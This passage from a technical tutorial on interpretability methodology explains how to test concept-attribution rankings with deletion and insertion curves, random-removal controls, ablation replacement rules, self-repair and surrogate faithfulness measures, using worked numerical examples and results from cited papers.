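| 3 | 12.87 | 47.80 | 79.16 | 54.91 |
| 5 | 3.86 | 22.08 | 81.72 | 76.42 |

Removing the five top-ranked contributors cut accuracy from 81.74% to 3.86%, while removing five random ones cut it to 22.08%. Without the random control, even a drop to 22.08% would have looked like evidence that the ranking worked.

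The gap between ranked and random removal is 15 percentage points at k = 1, 35 at k = 3 and 18 at k = 5. It narrows between k = 3 and k = 5 because a prediction typically depends on only about ten candidate concepts. Five concepts drawn at random from ten include 2.5 of the top five on average, so the two procedures remove more of the same concepts as k grows. The gap also narrows when the experimenters keep the selected concepts instead of removing them, reaching 5 points at k = 5.

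Keeping the top five concepts preserved nearly all of the accuracy, but this follows almost directly from the design, because the classifier uses only five concepts per class. The results for k = 1 to 3 are more informative, and they also hold on CUB, a set of bird photographs. Removing the top three concepts there lowered accuracy from 76.46% to 7.58%, while removing three random contributors lowered it to 27.24%.

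The scores in this experiment are terms of a sum, not integrated gradients, which makes the classifier similar to the additive case, where ranking by contribution is provably optimal. A large advantage over random removal is therefore unsurprising, and is little evidence about rankings in deeper layers.

### Random directions and other learned vectors

Some methods remove a direction from an activation instead of changing a coefficient. The obvious control is to remove a random direction, but this can be as weak a control as random draws from a whole dictionary. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared it with a stronger control in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*.

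They trained a network that assigns the activation of each word to one of 400 learned concept vectors. For every sentence, they used integrated gradients to find the most important word and looked up its concept vector. They then removed the component along this vector from the sentence's representation and tested whether a probe, trained on unchanged representations, could still predict the sentence's label. As controls, they removed either a random direction or another concept vector that was in use elsewhere in the dataset, averaging over five draws of the latter. Three of their results for the probe's accuracy, in percent, are:

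| Model and task | Nothing removed | Random direction | Other concept vectors | Vector of the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.77 | 81.90 | 61.97 | 5.94 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.75 | 68.75 | 28.63 | 9.92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news topics | 88.75 | 88.83 | 71.40 | 75.36 |

For RoBERTa on news topics, comparison with a random direction exaggerates the effect of choosing the right concept. Accuracy was 68.75% after removing a random direction and 9.92% after removing the chosen concept. Removing other concept vectors lowered it to 28.63%, which accounts for about 70% of that difference.

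A random direction is a weak control because activations have many dimensions. RoBERTa's have 768, so a random direction accounts for only 1/768 of an activation's squared length on average, and removing it changes very little. The concept vectors are averages of activations, so they probably share components with the activations of most sentences.

The vector of the top word did more damage than the other concept vectors in eight of the nine combinations of model and task for which Garg and colleagues report this control. The exception is Qwen on news topics, where the chosen vector did clearly more damage than the random direction but 4 percentage points less than the other concept vectors. This case would have counted as a success if the random direction had been the only control. Even the stronger control, which uses other concept vectors, is somewhat lenient, because the draws favoured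 vectors far from the chosen one.

The film reviews have only two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 5.94% means the probe mostly gave the altered sentence the opposite label, rather than lacking information about it. The experiment also doesn't test a ranking of concepts, since integrated gradients only selected the word. And it measures the probe's predictions instead of the language model's.

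### What the size of the gap depends on

For each example, a random control should remove as many concepts as the ranking does. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) matched this number for each text in *Gated Concept Adapters* because their texts can have several correct labels. They attached small modules to a language model to read concept strengths from several layers, and trained a classifier on these strengths alone. For each correct label, they set to zero the ten concepts that supported it most. A text with three emotions could lose up to 30 concepts this way, so for the control they removed the same number at random from that text.

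On GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, removing the top concepts lowered the probability of the selected labels by 0.283 on average. Random removal lowered it by 0.001.

The random concepts may have been active even though removing them had almost no effect. In another test by Ranjbar and colleagues, a version of Qwen filled in missing verbs using 768 concepts, of which about 546 had strengths above 0.1. Removing top-ranked concepts lowered the logit of the correct verb by 5.40, and random removal lowered it by 0.16. Most of the randomly chosen concepts must have been active, but their effects may have been small or may have cancelled out. A control that randomly removed only positive contributors would distinguish between these explanations.

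Ranjbar and colleagues conclude that the gap between ranked and random removal measures how much the classifier relies on the top-ranked concepts, but not whether those concepts are meaningful. They also trained versions without the training terms that encourage selective and distinct concepts. On GoEmotions, these versions had larger gaps, 0.368 with several layers and 0.479 with one layer, compared with 0.282 for the main version, even though their concepts were more strongly correlated with each other. With one layer, all the evidence passes through a single set of concepts, so removing ten of them does more damage.

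The gap between the ranked and random curves depends on how concentrated the influence is in a few concepts, as well as on how good the ranking is, so a comparison of two rankings should use the same model, dictionary and examples for both.

### How many random draws to take

If each example has its own ranking, each should have its own random draws. Let σ_d be how much the true advantage of the ranking varies between examples, and σ_w how much the effect of random removal varies between draws on the same example. With N examples and R draws for each, the standard error of the average advantage is

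√((σ_d² + σ_w²/R) / N)

For σ_d = 0.5, σ_w = 1 and N = 300, the standard error is 0.065 with one draw per example, 0.034 with ten and 0.029 with 100. Ten draws are worth the compute here, but 100 are hardly better. A ranking for a single input has no other examples to average over, so its standard error comes only from the variation between draws and is 0.32 with ten draws and 0.10 with 100.

If one ranking covers a whole task, each random order should also apply to all the examples. Testing one random order on 1,000 examples measures that order precisely, but the order could by chance begin with an influential concept, and more examples would not correct this. The experimenter therefore needs many random orders. If b out of R random orders do at least as well as the ranking, the estimated probability of such a good result by chance is (b + 1)/(R + 1). Reaching 0.05 therefore requires at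 least 19 random orders, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99.

Beating the random average is much easier. In the four-concept example, gradient times coefficient has a deletion area of 2.03, better than the random average of 2.29. But 8 of the 24 possible orders have an area of 2.03 or less, so a random order does at least as well a third of the time. No order beats the one from integrated gradients, but a random order still has a one in twelve chance of matching it, so four concepts on one input are too few to show that a ranking is better than chance.

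Plots of random baselines often include a shaded band, which can mean two things. A band that contains 95% of the individual random curves shows whether the ranking beats a typical random order. A 95% interval for the average random curve is narrower and shrinks as the experimenter adds draws, so with enough draws almost any ranking's curve will fall outside it. The experimenter should label which one the plot shows.

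### Paired differences and intervals

Some examples have much larger outputs than others, and this variation can hide a consistent advantage. The remedy is to subtract the average random effect from the ranking's effect on the same example. Suppose that removing ten concepts lowers the logit by these amounts:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked removal | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 2.80 |
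| Random removal, average | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 2.12 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The paired differences between the two rows are all between 0.5 and 0.9. The average advantage is 0.68, with a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.90. Treating the rows as unrelated samples gives the same average but a standard error of 1.40, which would make the advantage indistinguishable from zero.

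With more examples, the experimenter can compute the interval by bootstrapping, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The experimenter draws examples with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, computes the average difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. Each draw should include an example's entire curve, since neighbouring points on a curve share most of their removals. If many examples come from the same sentence template, drawing whole templates is safer.

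An interval reflects only the variation used to compute it. Ranjbar and colleagues report a gap of 0.2817 ± 0.0166 on GoEmotions, where 0.0166 is the standard deviation over five training runs. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.30 for the average gap over retrained models. The interval doesn't directly measure how much the gap varies from text to text.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives no intervals for the removal experiment, but with 50,000 images the standard error of each accuracy is at most 0.22 percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 35 points. It does give an interval for a different control, which tests whether the concepts have the right names, something a comparison with random removal cannot do. When the experimenters strengthened the concepts that an object detector had found in each image, accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. When they shuffled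 which concept each label referred to, keeping the number of labels per image and the overall frequency of concepts the same, accuracy was 81.08%. This is 5.98 points lower than with the unshuffled labels, with a 95% interval of 5.70 to 6.24 for the difference.

The experimenter should decide before seeing the results whether to compare the areas under the curves or the outputs at a particular k. Choosing the k with the largest gap afterward exaggerates the ranking's advantage over random removal, because some of that gap is due to chance.

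### Reading the shapes

The clearest sign of a good ranking is a curve that drops below the random baseline early. In the ImageNet experiment, removing a single top concept left accuracy 15 points below that baseline. The start of the curve matters most because all the curves meet once no concepts are left. If the curves separate only after many removals, the ranking probably places weak concepts above irrelevant ones but does not put the strongest first.

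A plateau followed by a drop can come from redundancy, where a second concept keeps the output up until it is removed too. It can also come from the choice of output to measure. Suppose a model picks between two answers, its logit difference is 8, and each removal lowers the difference by 1. The probability of the original answer is 0.9997 at the start, 0.993 after three removals, 0.88 after six, 0.5 after eight and 0.12 after ten. The probability plateaus and then drops, although the logit difference falls in a straight line. Accuracy can also plateau and then drop, because it changes only when another answer overtakes the right one. If the plateau never ends, the error term or a part of the network outside the dictionary may be producing the output.

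When the ranked and random curves cross, the ranking is better for some numbers of concepts and worse for others. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* contains an example from retraining instead of ablation. The experimenters chose a subset of the concepts, either by rank or at random, and trained a new classifier with only those. The accuracies on the bird photographs were:

| Concepts kept | By rank | At random |
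|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.62% | 10.92% |
| 100 | 48.08% | 24.25% |
| 200 | 60.16% | 65.54% |
| 300 | 70.74% | 72.44% |

The likely reason is coverage, the share of images that contain at least one concept from the subset. With 50 concepts, the ranked subset covered 45% of the images and the random subset covered 23%. With 200 concepts, the figures were 83% and 85%. Concepts that score well individually can apply to the same images, so a larger set of them can leave other images uncovered. The area under the curve would combine the results for small and large subsets into one number. If people will read only the top ten concepts, the comparison at small k is the relevant one.

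A rising deletion curve means the removed concepts were lowering the output. This is normal at the end of a signed ranking, because the concepts with negative scores come last. A rise at the start suggests that the experimenter ranked by absolute score, got the sign of the output wrong, or used scores that are wrong for this ablation. Small rises may also be noise. In one experiment by Garg and colleagues, removing sparse autoencoder features raised a probe's accuracy on toxic comments from 91.21% to 91.85%, a change small enough to need a confidence interval before anyone tries to explain it.

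A ranking can also do worse than random removal, as the chosen concept vectors did for Qwen on news topics. The experimenter should first check the interval for the paired difference, and then whether the random removals changed the activation more. Matching the removals on size would correct for that. Running the reversed order helps find sign errors, because a ranking with the wrong signs will do worse than random order while its reverse does better. The experimenter can also check the insertion curve, since a ranking can pass one test and fail the other, as gradient times coefficient does in the four-concept example. If neither the ranking nor its reverse differs from random order, the concepts may all matter about equally, as Lundstrom and colleagues suggested for the second-to-last layer of their image classifier.

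## Choosing how to remove a concept, and what removal does to the model

An ablation can lower the output even if the concept was unimportant, because the altered activation may be unlike any that occurred in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, when they chose axioms over tests that alter pixels. They worried less about linear and logistic models, which are too simple for removing one feature to cause strange interactions.

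Suppose a concept's coefficient c lies between 4 and 6 on every natural input, with a mean of 5, and the output is

F = 2 − 4·ReLU(1 − c)

F is 2 for every coefficient above 1, so the concept's natural variation never affects it. Setting the coefficient to zero lowers F to −2, while setting it to the mean changes nothing. On an input where c is 5, integrated gradients from a reference point of zero scores the concept at 4, and zero ablation seems to confirm the high rank. Both results depend on how the model behaves at coefficients that never occur naturally. They do show that F depends on the concept being present, but the model doesn't use the concept to tell one input from another, so the experimenter has to decide which kind of influence to measure.

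Comparison with random removal only partly answers the objection, because top-ranked concepts often have larger coefficients than random ones.

### What to put in the concept's place

Setting a coefficient to zero removes everything the concept contributes, including any constant amount that later layers depend on. As with reference points, zero suits sparse autoencoder features better than units that are always active. Arora and colleagues note that zero ablation can push activations outside their usual range.

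Replacing a concept's value with its mean removes only the variation and keeps the constant amount. But if the concept is either strongly present or absent, it never actually takes that mean value.

Replacing a concept's coefficient with its value from another input always gives a value the model can produce, though the combination of coefficients may be new. If fur and drooping ears always occur together, replacing only the fur coefficient with its value from a photograph of a car leaves drooping ears without fur. When several concepts are removed, taking all the replacements from the same photograph keeps them consistent with each other, but not with the concepts left in place. The car's coefficients may also raise the logit for "car", so the experiment combines the effect of removing one concept with the effect of adding others. The result varies with the photograph, so the experimenter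 has to average over several.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, replace an activation with the same constant on every input, chosen to minimize the model's average loss over a dataset. The aim is to remove the information the activation carries about the current input without causing further harm. By definition, this constant gives an average loss no higher than zero or the mean would. It also does no worse on average than random values from other inputs, because their expected loss is an average over many constants, none of which gives a lower average loss than the optimal one.

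To see how the rules differ, suppose a coefficient is 0 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, and a later layer computes min(c, 1). The loss is the squared change in that layer's result:

| Replacement | Value | Change if c was 0 | Change if c was 4 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Another input | 0 or 4 | 0 or +1 | −1 or 0 | 0.5 |
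| Optimal constant | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation do the same average damage, but zero ablation damages the half of the inputs where the concept is present, and mean ablation damages the half where it is absent. When the concept is present, mean ablation changes the activation from 4 to 2, which has no effect because the later layer responds the same way to both. A deletion curve for that input would show the concept as irrelevant. The optimal constant, 0.5, halves the average damage, but it never occurs in the data, so using it doesn't make the activation any more natural.

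Optimal ablation also needs an optimization run, and in principle a new one for every point on the deletion curve, since the best constant for one concept can change once a redundant concept is removed. It only makes sense over a dataset, because for a single input the least damaging constant is usually the coefficient's actual value, and substituting that changes nothing.

### How far the rule moves the results

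Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that circuit faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about ablation, such as which value replaces an activation and whether the experimenter ablates components or the connections between them. They conclude that a score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, and that the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

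The faithfulness formula makes the problem worse because it subtracts the fully ablated model's logit difference in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. Under zero ablation, the circuit alone reaches 3 and the fully ablated model 0, so faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. Under mean ablation, the circuit reaches 3.2 and the fully ablated model 2, so faithfulness is (3.2 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.60. Switching to mean ablation raises the circuit's logit difference but lowers its faithfulness. A deletion curve in raw units avoids the division, but its end point still depends on the replacement values.

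Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test under three replacement rules in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*. Their classifier, ConceptTime, cuts a recording such as an electroencephalogram (EEG) into patches and describes each patch by its degree of membership in each of a small set of concepts. They ranked the patches, replaced the memberships of the top-ranked ones, and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

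At first they replaced the memberships with zeros. But the memberships of a real patch always add up to 1, so the classifier had never been trained on a row of zeros. So they repeated the test on a dataset of epileptic seizures with two valid replacements: equal membership in every concept, and the average membership at that position in the training data.

Two rankings beat random order under all three rules. One came from GradientSHAP, a method related to integrated gradients, and the other from how closely each patch matched its nearest concept. With equal memberships, the areas under the deletion curves were 0.751 for the ranking by match, 0.763 for GradientSHAP and 0.788 for random order. With zeros, the ranking by match had an area of 0.804. If the two experiments otherwise used the same settings, switching from equal memberships to zeros raised the area by 0.053, more than the 0.037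 gap between this ranking and random order with equal memberships. Areas from studies with different replacement rules are therefore not comparable, even when the order of the methods stays the same.

The seizure data also show how the replacement can affect the level of the curve. Four of the original dataset's five equally large classes are non-seizure, so always answering "non-seizure" would be right about 80% of the time. Since the average accuracy is 75%, the classifier must score below 80% on part of the curve, by answering "seizure" too often. Some of the area therefore reflects which answer the classifier gives when its input is blank. The test removed whole patches instead of single concepts, so it is only indirect evidence about a concept ranking.

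### Remedies from tests on input features

Researchers have tried several ways to separate importance from unfamiliarity when testing pixel and word rankings. In ROAR (remove and retrain), Hooker and colleagues (2019) delete the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, train a new model on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. The new model was trained on such images, so unfamiliarity can no longer explain a drop in accuracy. Comparing five rankings at ten levels of deletion means training 50 models, which takes a lot of compute.

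ROAR also changes what the experiment measures. It tests whether the remaining features contain enough information for the task, rather than whether the original model used the deleted ones. If two features carry the same information and the original model relied on one of them, a new model trained without it can learn to use the other, and its accuracy will not fall. With internal concepts, retraining the whole network would also change the activations, so the dictionary would no longer fit them. The experimenter could freeze the layers up to the dictionary and retrain only the later ones, but the experiment is meant to test how those later layers originally used the concepts.

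The shape of a deleted region can also reveal the image's class, as a bird-shaped hole would. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026), this problem led to the method ROAD (Rong and colleagues, 2022). ROAD fills each deleted pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, and needs no retraining.

Although concepts have no neighbours in this sense, an experimenter could predict a removed coefficient from the remaining ones, but the prediction may restore what the ablation removed. If the coefficient for drooping ears is always twice the one for fur, the prediction recovers the fur coefficient exactly, and the ablation has no effect even if the model relies on fur. Removal can therefore be less complete when the replacement is more consistent with the other concepts.

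F-Fidelity, by Zheng and colleagues (2024), fine-tunes the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, then tests the rankings on the fine-tuned model, removing no more of each input than was removed during fine-tuning. The same fine-tuned model can test every ranking, and because the missing parts are chosen at random, the choice carries no information about the class. This method is the easiest of the three to adapt to concepts, because the experimenter can keep the dictionary unchanged and fine-tune only the later layers while ablating random coefficients. But the fine-tuned layers may learn to compensate for the loss of any particular concept, so the experimenter should check that they still give the original outputs and similar attribution scores.

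D'Amicantonio and Bondarev study detectors that score how abnormal each part of a video is. Their own method regenerates the features that a frozen encoder feeds into the detector, instead of deleting them. They describe each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. A diffusion model, which builds data by removing noise step by step, then regenerates the features from either the complete graph or a graph with some nodes removed.

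On a dataset of surveillance videos, regenerating from the complete graph lowered the frame-level AUC of six detectors by at most 0.30 points. This AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate abnormal frames from normal ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Removing the chains of nodes that lead to an outcome lowered the AUC by 4.23 to 6.78 points, while the effect of removing the same number of random nodes ranged from a loss of 1.13 points to a gain of 1.45. On the abnormal videos, removing the outcome chains lowered the AUC by an average of 10.46 points, while removing random nodes raised it by 0.43. Both kinds of removal moved the features of these videos about equally far, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference.

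However, the result depends on how D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the system. They trained the graph encoder to separate graphs with their outcome chains from graphs without them. When they dropped this objective, removing outcome chains did no more damage than removing random nodes. When they also trained the generator to separate the two versions, removing outcome chains did clearly more damage than removing random nodes for only one of the six detectors, and clearly less for two. The encoder's objective also uses labels for which training videos are abnormal, and keeps the two versions of a normal video close together. This gives outcome chains an advantage on a measure that compares abnormal frames with normal ones. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore advise against reading the drop as the removal of a concept.

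### Removing equal amounts of information

Two rankings can also get different results because one test removes more than the other. Zhao and Shan (2024) designed two tests for language models, both of which keep or drop words at random instead of strictly in ranked order. In Soft-NS, each word's attribution score is its probability of staying in the input, and the test sets a dropped word's vector to zero. A good ranking should keep the model's predictions close to the originals. In Soft-NC, the score is the probability that the word drops out, and a good ranking should change the predictions a lot.

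Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words in Soft-NS, regardless of which words they are. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients kept 18 words on average, while random scores kept 80 and did better on Soft-NS (0.132 against 0.089).

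Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + ... + sₘ^α) / m = π

Here m is the number of words. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them half those scores, 0.45, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. The first keeps 1.6 words on average and the second 0.8, although both rank the words in the same order. With a target of 0.4, the first method's scores stay the same. The second method needs an α of about 0.5, which changes its scores to roughly 0.67, 0.50, 0.22 and 0.22. Both methods then keep 1.6 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

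After the correction, random scores had the lowest average on the Soft-NS test for both language models. On the Soft-NC test, integrated gradients beat random scores on one model, 0.864 to 0.779, but tied with them at 0.499 on the other. The methods mostly beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need more context or the methods order the top words badly. They acknowledge that inputs with zeroed word vectors may still differ from natural text.

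A concept deletion curve compares rankings at the same number of removed concepts, but removing the top concepts in one ranking may change the activation more than removing those in another. To compare rankings at equal amounts of change, the experimenter can plot the output against the distance between the original and altered activations instead of the number of concepts removed. If a ranking's advantage then disappears, it probably placed large concepts first rather than influential ones.

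### When later layers compensate

Self-repair is the tendency of later parts of a network to make up for a removed component. Wang and colleagues (2022) saw it in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. When they ablated the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that supplied the name, backup heads took over much of their function. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same effect between whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on general text in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it more than made up for the removed head. These experiments all removed heads or layers, so they don't measure how strong self-repair is when a single concept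 is removed.

To measure it, experimenters compare a component's direct effect, with later components held at their original values, to its total effect, with the rest of the network free to respond. Take a concept a with a coefficient of 1 and a later concept b that becomes active only when a is weak:

b = ReLU(0.8 − a), F = 2a + 2b

At the input, b is 0 and F is 2. Removing a while holding b at 0 lowers F by 2, which is the direct effect. If the network recomputes b after the removal, b rises to 0.8 and F falls only to 1.6. The total effect is therefore a drop of 0.4, so self-repair offsets 80% of the direct effect.

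Under gradient times coefficient, a's score is 2, which is its direct effect, because b doesn't respond to small changes at the input. Under integrated gradients starting from a = 0, a's score is 0.4, because the path crosses the region where b is active. b has a coefficient of 0 and a score of 0. If the ranking covers both layers, removing a barely moves the deletion curve, and removing b then lowers it by 1.6, where the scores predict no change. This differs from the redundancy in the four-concept example, where both concepts were active from the start and shared the credit.

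Normalization causes a simpler kind of self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda also observed. Suppose the final activation is (3, 4), the model divides it by the root mean square of its numbers, and the logit is the sum of the results. The root mean square is 3.54, so the logit is 0.85 + 1.13 = 1.98. Removing the 3 lowers the root mean square to 2.83, so the 4 now contributes 1.41. The logit falls by 0.57 instead of 0.85 because normalization makes up a third of the loss, without any backup component.

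Huang and Chan's fixed-routing test keeps the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, as it was on the original input. Their dynamic-routing test lets the model recompute the pattern after the concept is removed. Fixing the pattern prevents the model from using attention to compensate for the removal, but it also combines attention and content in a way the model would not produce. Recomputing the pattern shows what the model would have output without the concept. A small drop in the dynamic test may mean that the model can manage without the concept, even if it used the concept on the original input.

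### Keeping, removing or freezing the error term

The experimenter also has to choose whether to keep the error term. Keeping it makes the deletion curve start at the model's true output, but the error term can contain some of the removed concept. Sparse autoencoders are trained to avoid large coefficients, so they may underestimate a concept that is present. If an activation contains 2 units of fur and the autoencoder gives it a coefficient of 1.6, the error term holds the other 0.4. Setting the coefficient to zero then leaves a fifth of the concept in place.

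Leaving out the error term avoids this leak, but it is also an ablation. The curve starts at the output for the reconstruction, and the network may already be in an unfamiliar state before any concept is removed. If the original logit is 5 and the reconstruction gives 3, a curve from 3 to 0 shows how the concepts support the damaged output. The initial drop from 5 to 3 should be reported with the curve.

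A third option is to rank the error term with the concepts. Arora and colleagues include it in the circuit if its attribution score passes the same threshold used for the features. If the deletion curve drops steeply when the error term is removed, the output depends on something the concepts don't capture.

With dictionaries in several layers, the experimenter must also decide whether to recompute or freeze the later error terms. Suppose an early concept adds 2 units to a later activation, and the later dictionary captures 1.5 of them. If the experimenter removes the early concept and recomputes everything, all 2 units disappear. If the later error term is frozen, 0.5 units remain. Freezing also prevents self-repair through the error term, so it can make the measured drop smaller or larger. As with the residual in Steerling-8B, the frozen value must come from the original run.

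### The case for giving up deletion tests

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are too unreliable to use, partly because nobody knows how to delete a concept. The replacement value would have to remove every trace of the concept without affecting any other concept, and research on input features has shown that common choices such as zero do not guarantee this. Averaging over the values the concept could plausibly have taken would be more accurate but requires a lot of computation.

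They also argue that deletion can produce states outside the range of natural data, where a highly nonlinear model behaves unpredictably. Someone could exploit this. In work they cite on input features, researchers altered a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide that it relied on undesirable features when given natural inputs.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, leaves the activation alone and tries to predict the model's outputs from the explanation. For class i, the predicted logit is

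ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁p₁ + αᵢ₂p₂ + ... + αᵢₖpₖ

where the p's measure how strongly the activation expresses the class's concepts and the α's are the concepts' importance scores. This is a linear surrogate, a simple stand-in for the last layer with nothing to train. Kumar and Ahuja want the formula to be simple because a person reading the explanation has to do the same calculation mentally. They compare ŷ with the model's real logits over all classes, and also convert both to probabilities and compute how much probability the surrogate puts on the wrong classes. This second error runs from 0 to 1.

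To check the measure itself, they built three explanations whose order of quality is known in advance. The best one consists of the classifier's own output weights, with each weight vector's direction as the concept and its length as the importance. Another keeps the directions but draws the importance scores at random, and the worst also draws the directions at random. Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF and two earlier measures to an image classifier. One earlier measure, from the method ICE, rebuilds the activation from the concepts. The other, from ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to do so. The errors in probability were:

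| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random importance scores | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random directions and scores | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importance scores, so randomizing them makes no difference. ConceptSHAP's measure, in the version trained to predict classes, gives the fully random explanation the best score. Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. With random importance scores, the surrogate still matched the model's top class for 97.5% of images, so agreement on the top class reveals little about the rest of the output.

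Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven concept methods, with five concepts per class. The best on this task, a sparse autoencoder, still put 19.5% of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT, which its developers had evaluated by deleting concepts, put 87.8% on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of this error to the fact that methods like CRAFT find concepts using only images of one class. Those concepts describe other classes badly, and SURF counts errors on every class.

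### How strong the case is

The check with random explanations could also have tested deletion curves, but Kumar and Ahuja exclude deletion methods from their benchmark. Their evidence against deletion methods is therefore an argument and research on input features, not a measured failure. A deletion test would probably detect random importance scores, because they put the concepts in a random order. In the four-concept example, randomizing the scores raises the average deletion area from 1.66 to 2.29. It is less clear whether the test would detect random directions.

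The argument about unnatural states is also weakest in the final linear layer, which Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge is the only place SURF works. Removing a concept there lowers a logit by the same amount whatever other concepts are present, so the effect stays predictable. The choice between zero and the mean still matters in that layer. Unnatural states are a real danger in deeper layers, but SURF has no formula for them, and Kumar and Ahuja leave that extension to future work.

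Doubling every importance score leaves the ranking and its deletion curve unchanged, but it doubles the surrogate's logits and produces a large SURF error. SURF is therefore the better test of whether the scores have the right size, but it is unnecessarily strict if only their order matters. SURF also requires each score to be a weight per unit of the concept. An integrated gradients score already includes the coefficient, so a concept with a weight of 3 and a coefficient of 2 scores 6 from a reference point of zero. The right number to use in the SURF formula is the average gradient, 3, because using 6 would multiply by the coefficient again and predict a contribution of 12.

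In the last layer, an experimenter can run SURF alongside a deletion test. Deeper layers have no comparable second test, so the best available safeguard is to repeat the deletion test with at least two replacement rules and record how far each removal moves the activation. If a ranking beats random order under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, its top concepts may be like the one at the start of this section, which the model needed but never used to tell inputs apart.

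## Finding errors in the ranking that a good curve can hide

A ranking can clearly beat random removal and still put an essential concept last. Suppose a language model answers "Paris" only if it has recognized both that the question asks for a capital and that it concerns France. Let x1 be the coefficient of "capital city", x2 the coefficient of "France" and x3 the coefficient of a minor concept such as "place name". The output is

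F = min(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3

At (1, 3, 1), F is 1.2. Integrated gradients scores x1 at 1, x2 at 0 and x3 at 0.2, using a reference point of zero. As in the earlier min(x1, x2) example, x2 scores 0 because x1 is smaller all along the path. Yet removing x2 alone cuts F from 1.2 to 0.2, as much as removing x1 does.

| Test | Order | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Integrated gradients (x1, x3, x2) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
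| Deletion | Shapley values (x1, x2, x3) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Deletion | Average of random orders | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Insertion | Integrated gradients (x1, x3, x2) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Insertion | Shapley values (x1, x2, x3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.53 |
| Insertion | Average of random orders | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 0.38 |

The deletion curve does not show the error. Removing x1 takes the minimum to 0 even though x2 is still there. None of the six possible orders has a smaller deletion area, so the ranking does as well as possible on this test. It does as badly as possible on the insertion test, where again no order has a smaller area, because restoring x1 first has no effect while x2 is missing, and x2 comes back last.

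### Interactions and redundancy

Two concepts interact if the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present. To measure this, the experimenter removes each concept alone and then both:

interaction = drop from removing both − drop from removing the first − drop from removing the second

For "capital city" and "France", this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because neither has an effect without the other. For the redundant concepts c1 and c2 in the four-concept example, it is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. If the effects add up, it is 0.

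When the output depends on having two concepts together, removing either one lowers it, so a deletion curve can look good even if the ranking places the other too low. When two concepts are redundant, restoring either one is enough to raise the output, so an insertion curve can also look good with one of them ranked too low. Running both curves will usually catch both kinds of error.

Redundant concepts also split the score among themselves. Suppose ten concepts, all with a coefficient of 1, together contribute 2·min(1, c1 + ... + c10) to the output, and an eleventh contributes 0.25 by itself. Along the path, the sum reaches the limit of 1 when α is 0.1, so each of the ten scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The eleventh concept ranks first with 0.25, although the ten together supply 2 of the output's 2.25. The deletion curve falls from 2.25 to 2 when the eleventh concept is removed, stays there for the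 next nine removals, and drops to 0 at the last one.

Removing concepts one at a time would make all ten look irrelevant, and so would removing them in pairs, because any one of the ten is enough to keep the output up. Testing pairs is also practical only for a short list. Each pair takes one forward pass, and 50 active concepts form 1,225 pairs, but a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million. It is better to cluster concepts that point in similar directions or tend to be active together, and to remove each cluster as a unit. Here the cluster's scores add up to 2, which is exactly the drop from removing it.

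### What Shapley values do differently

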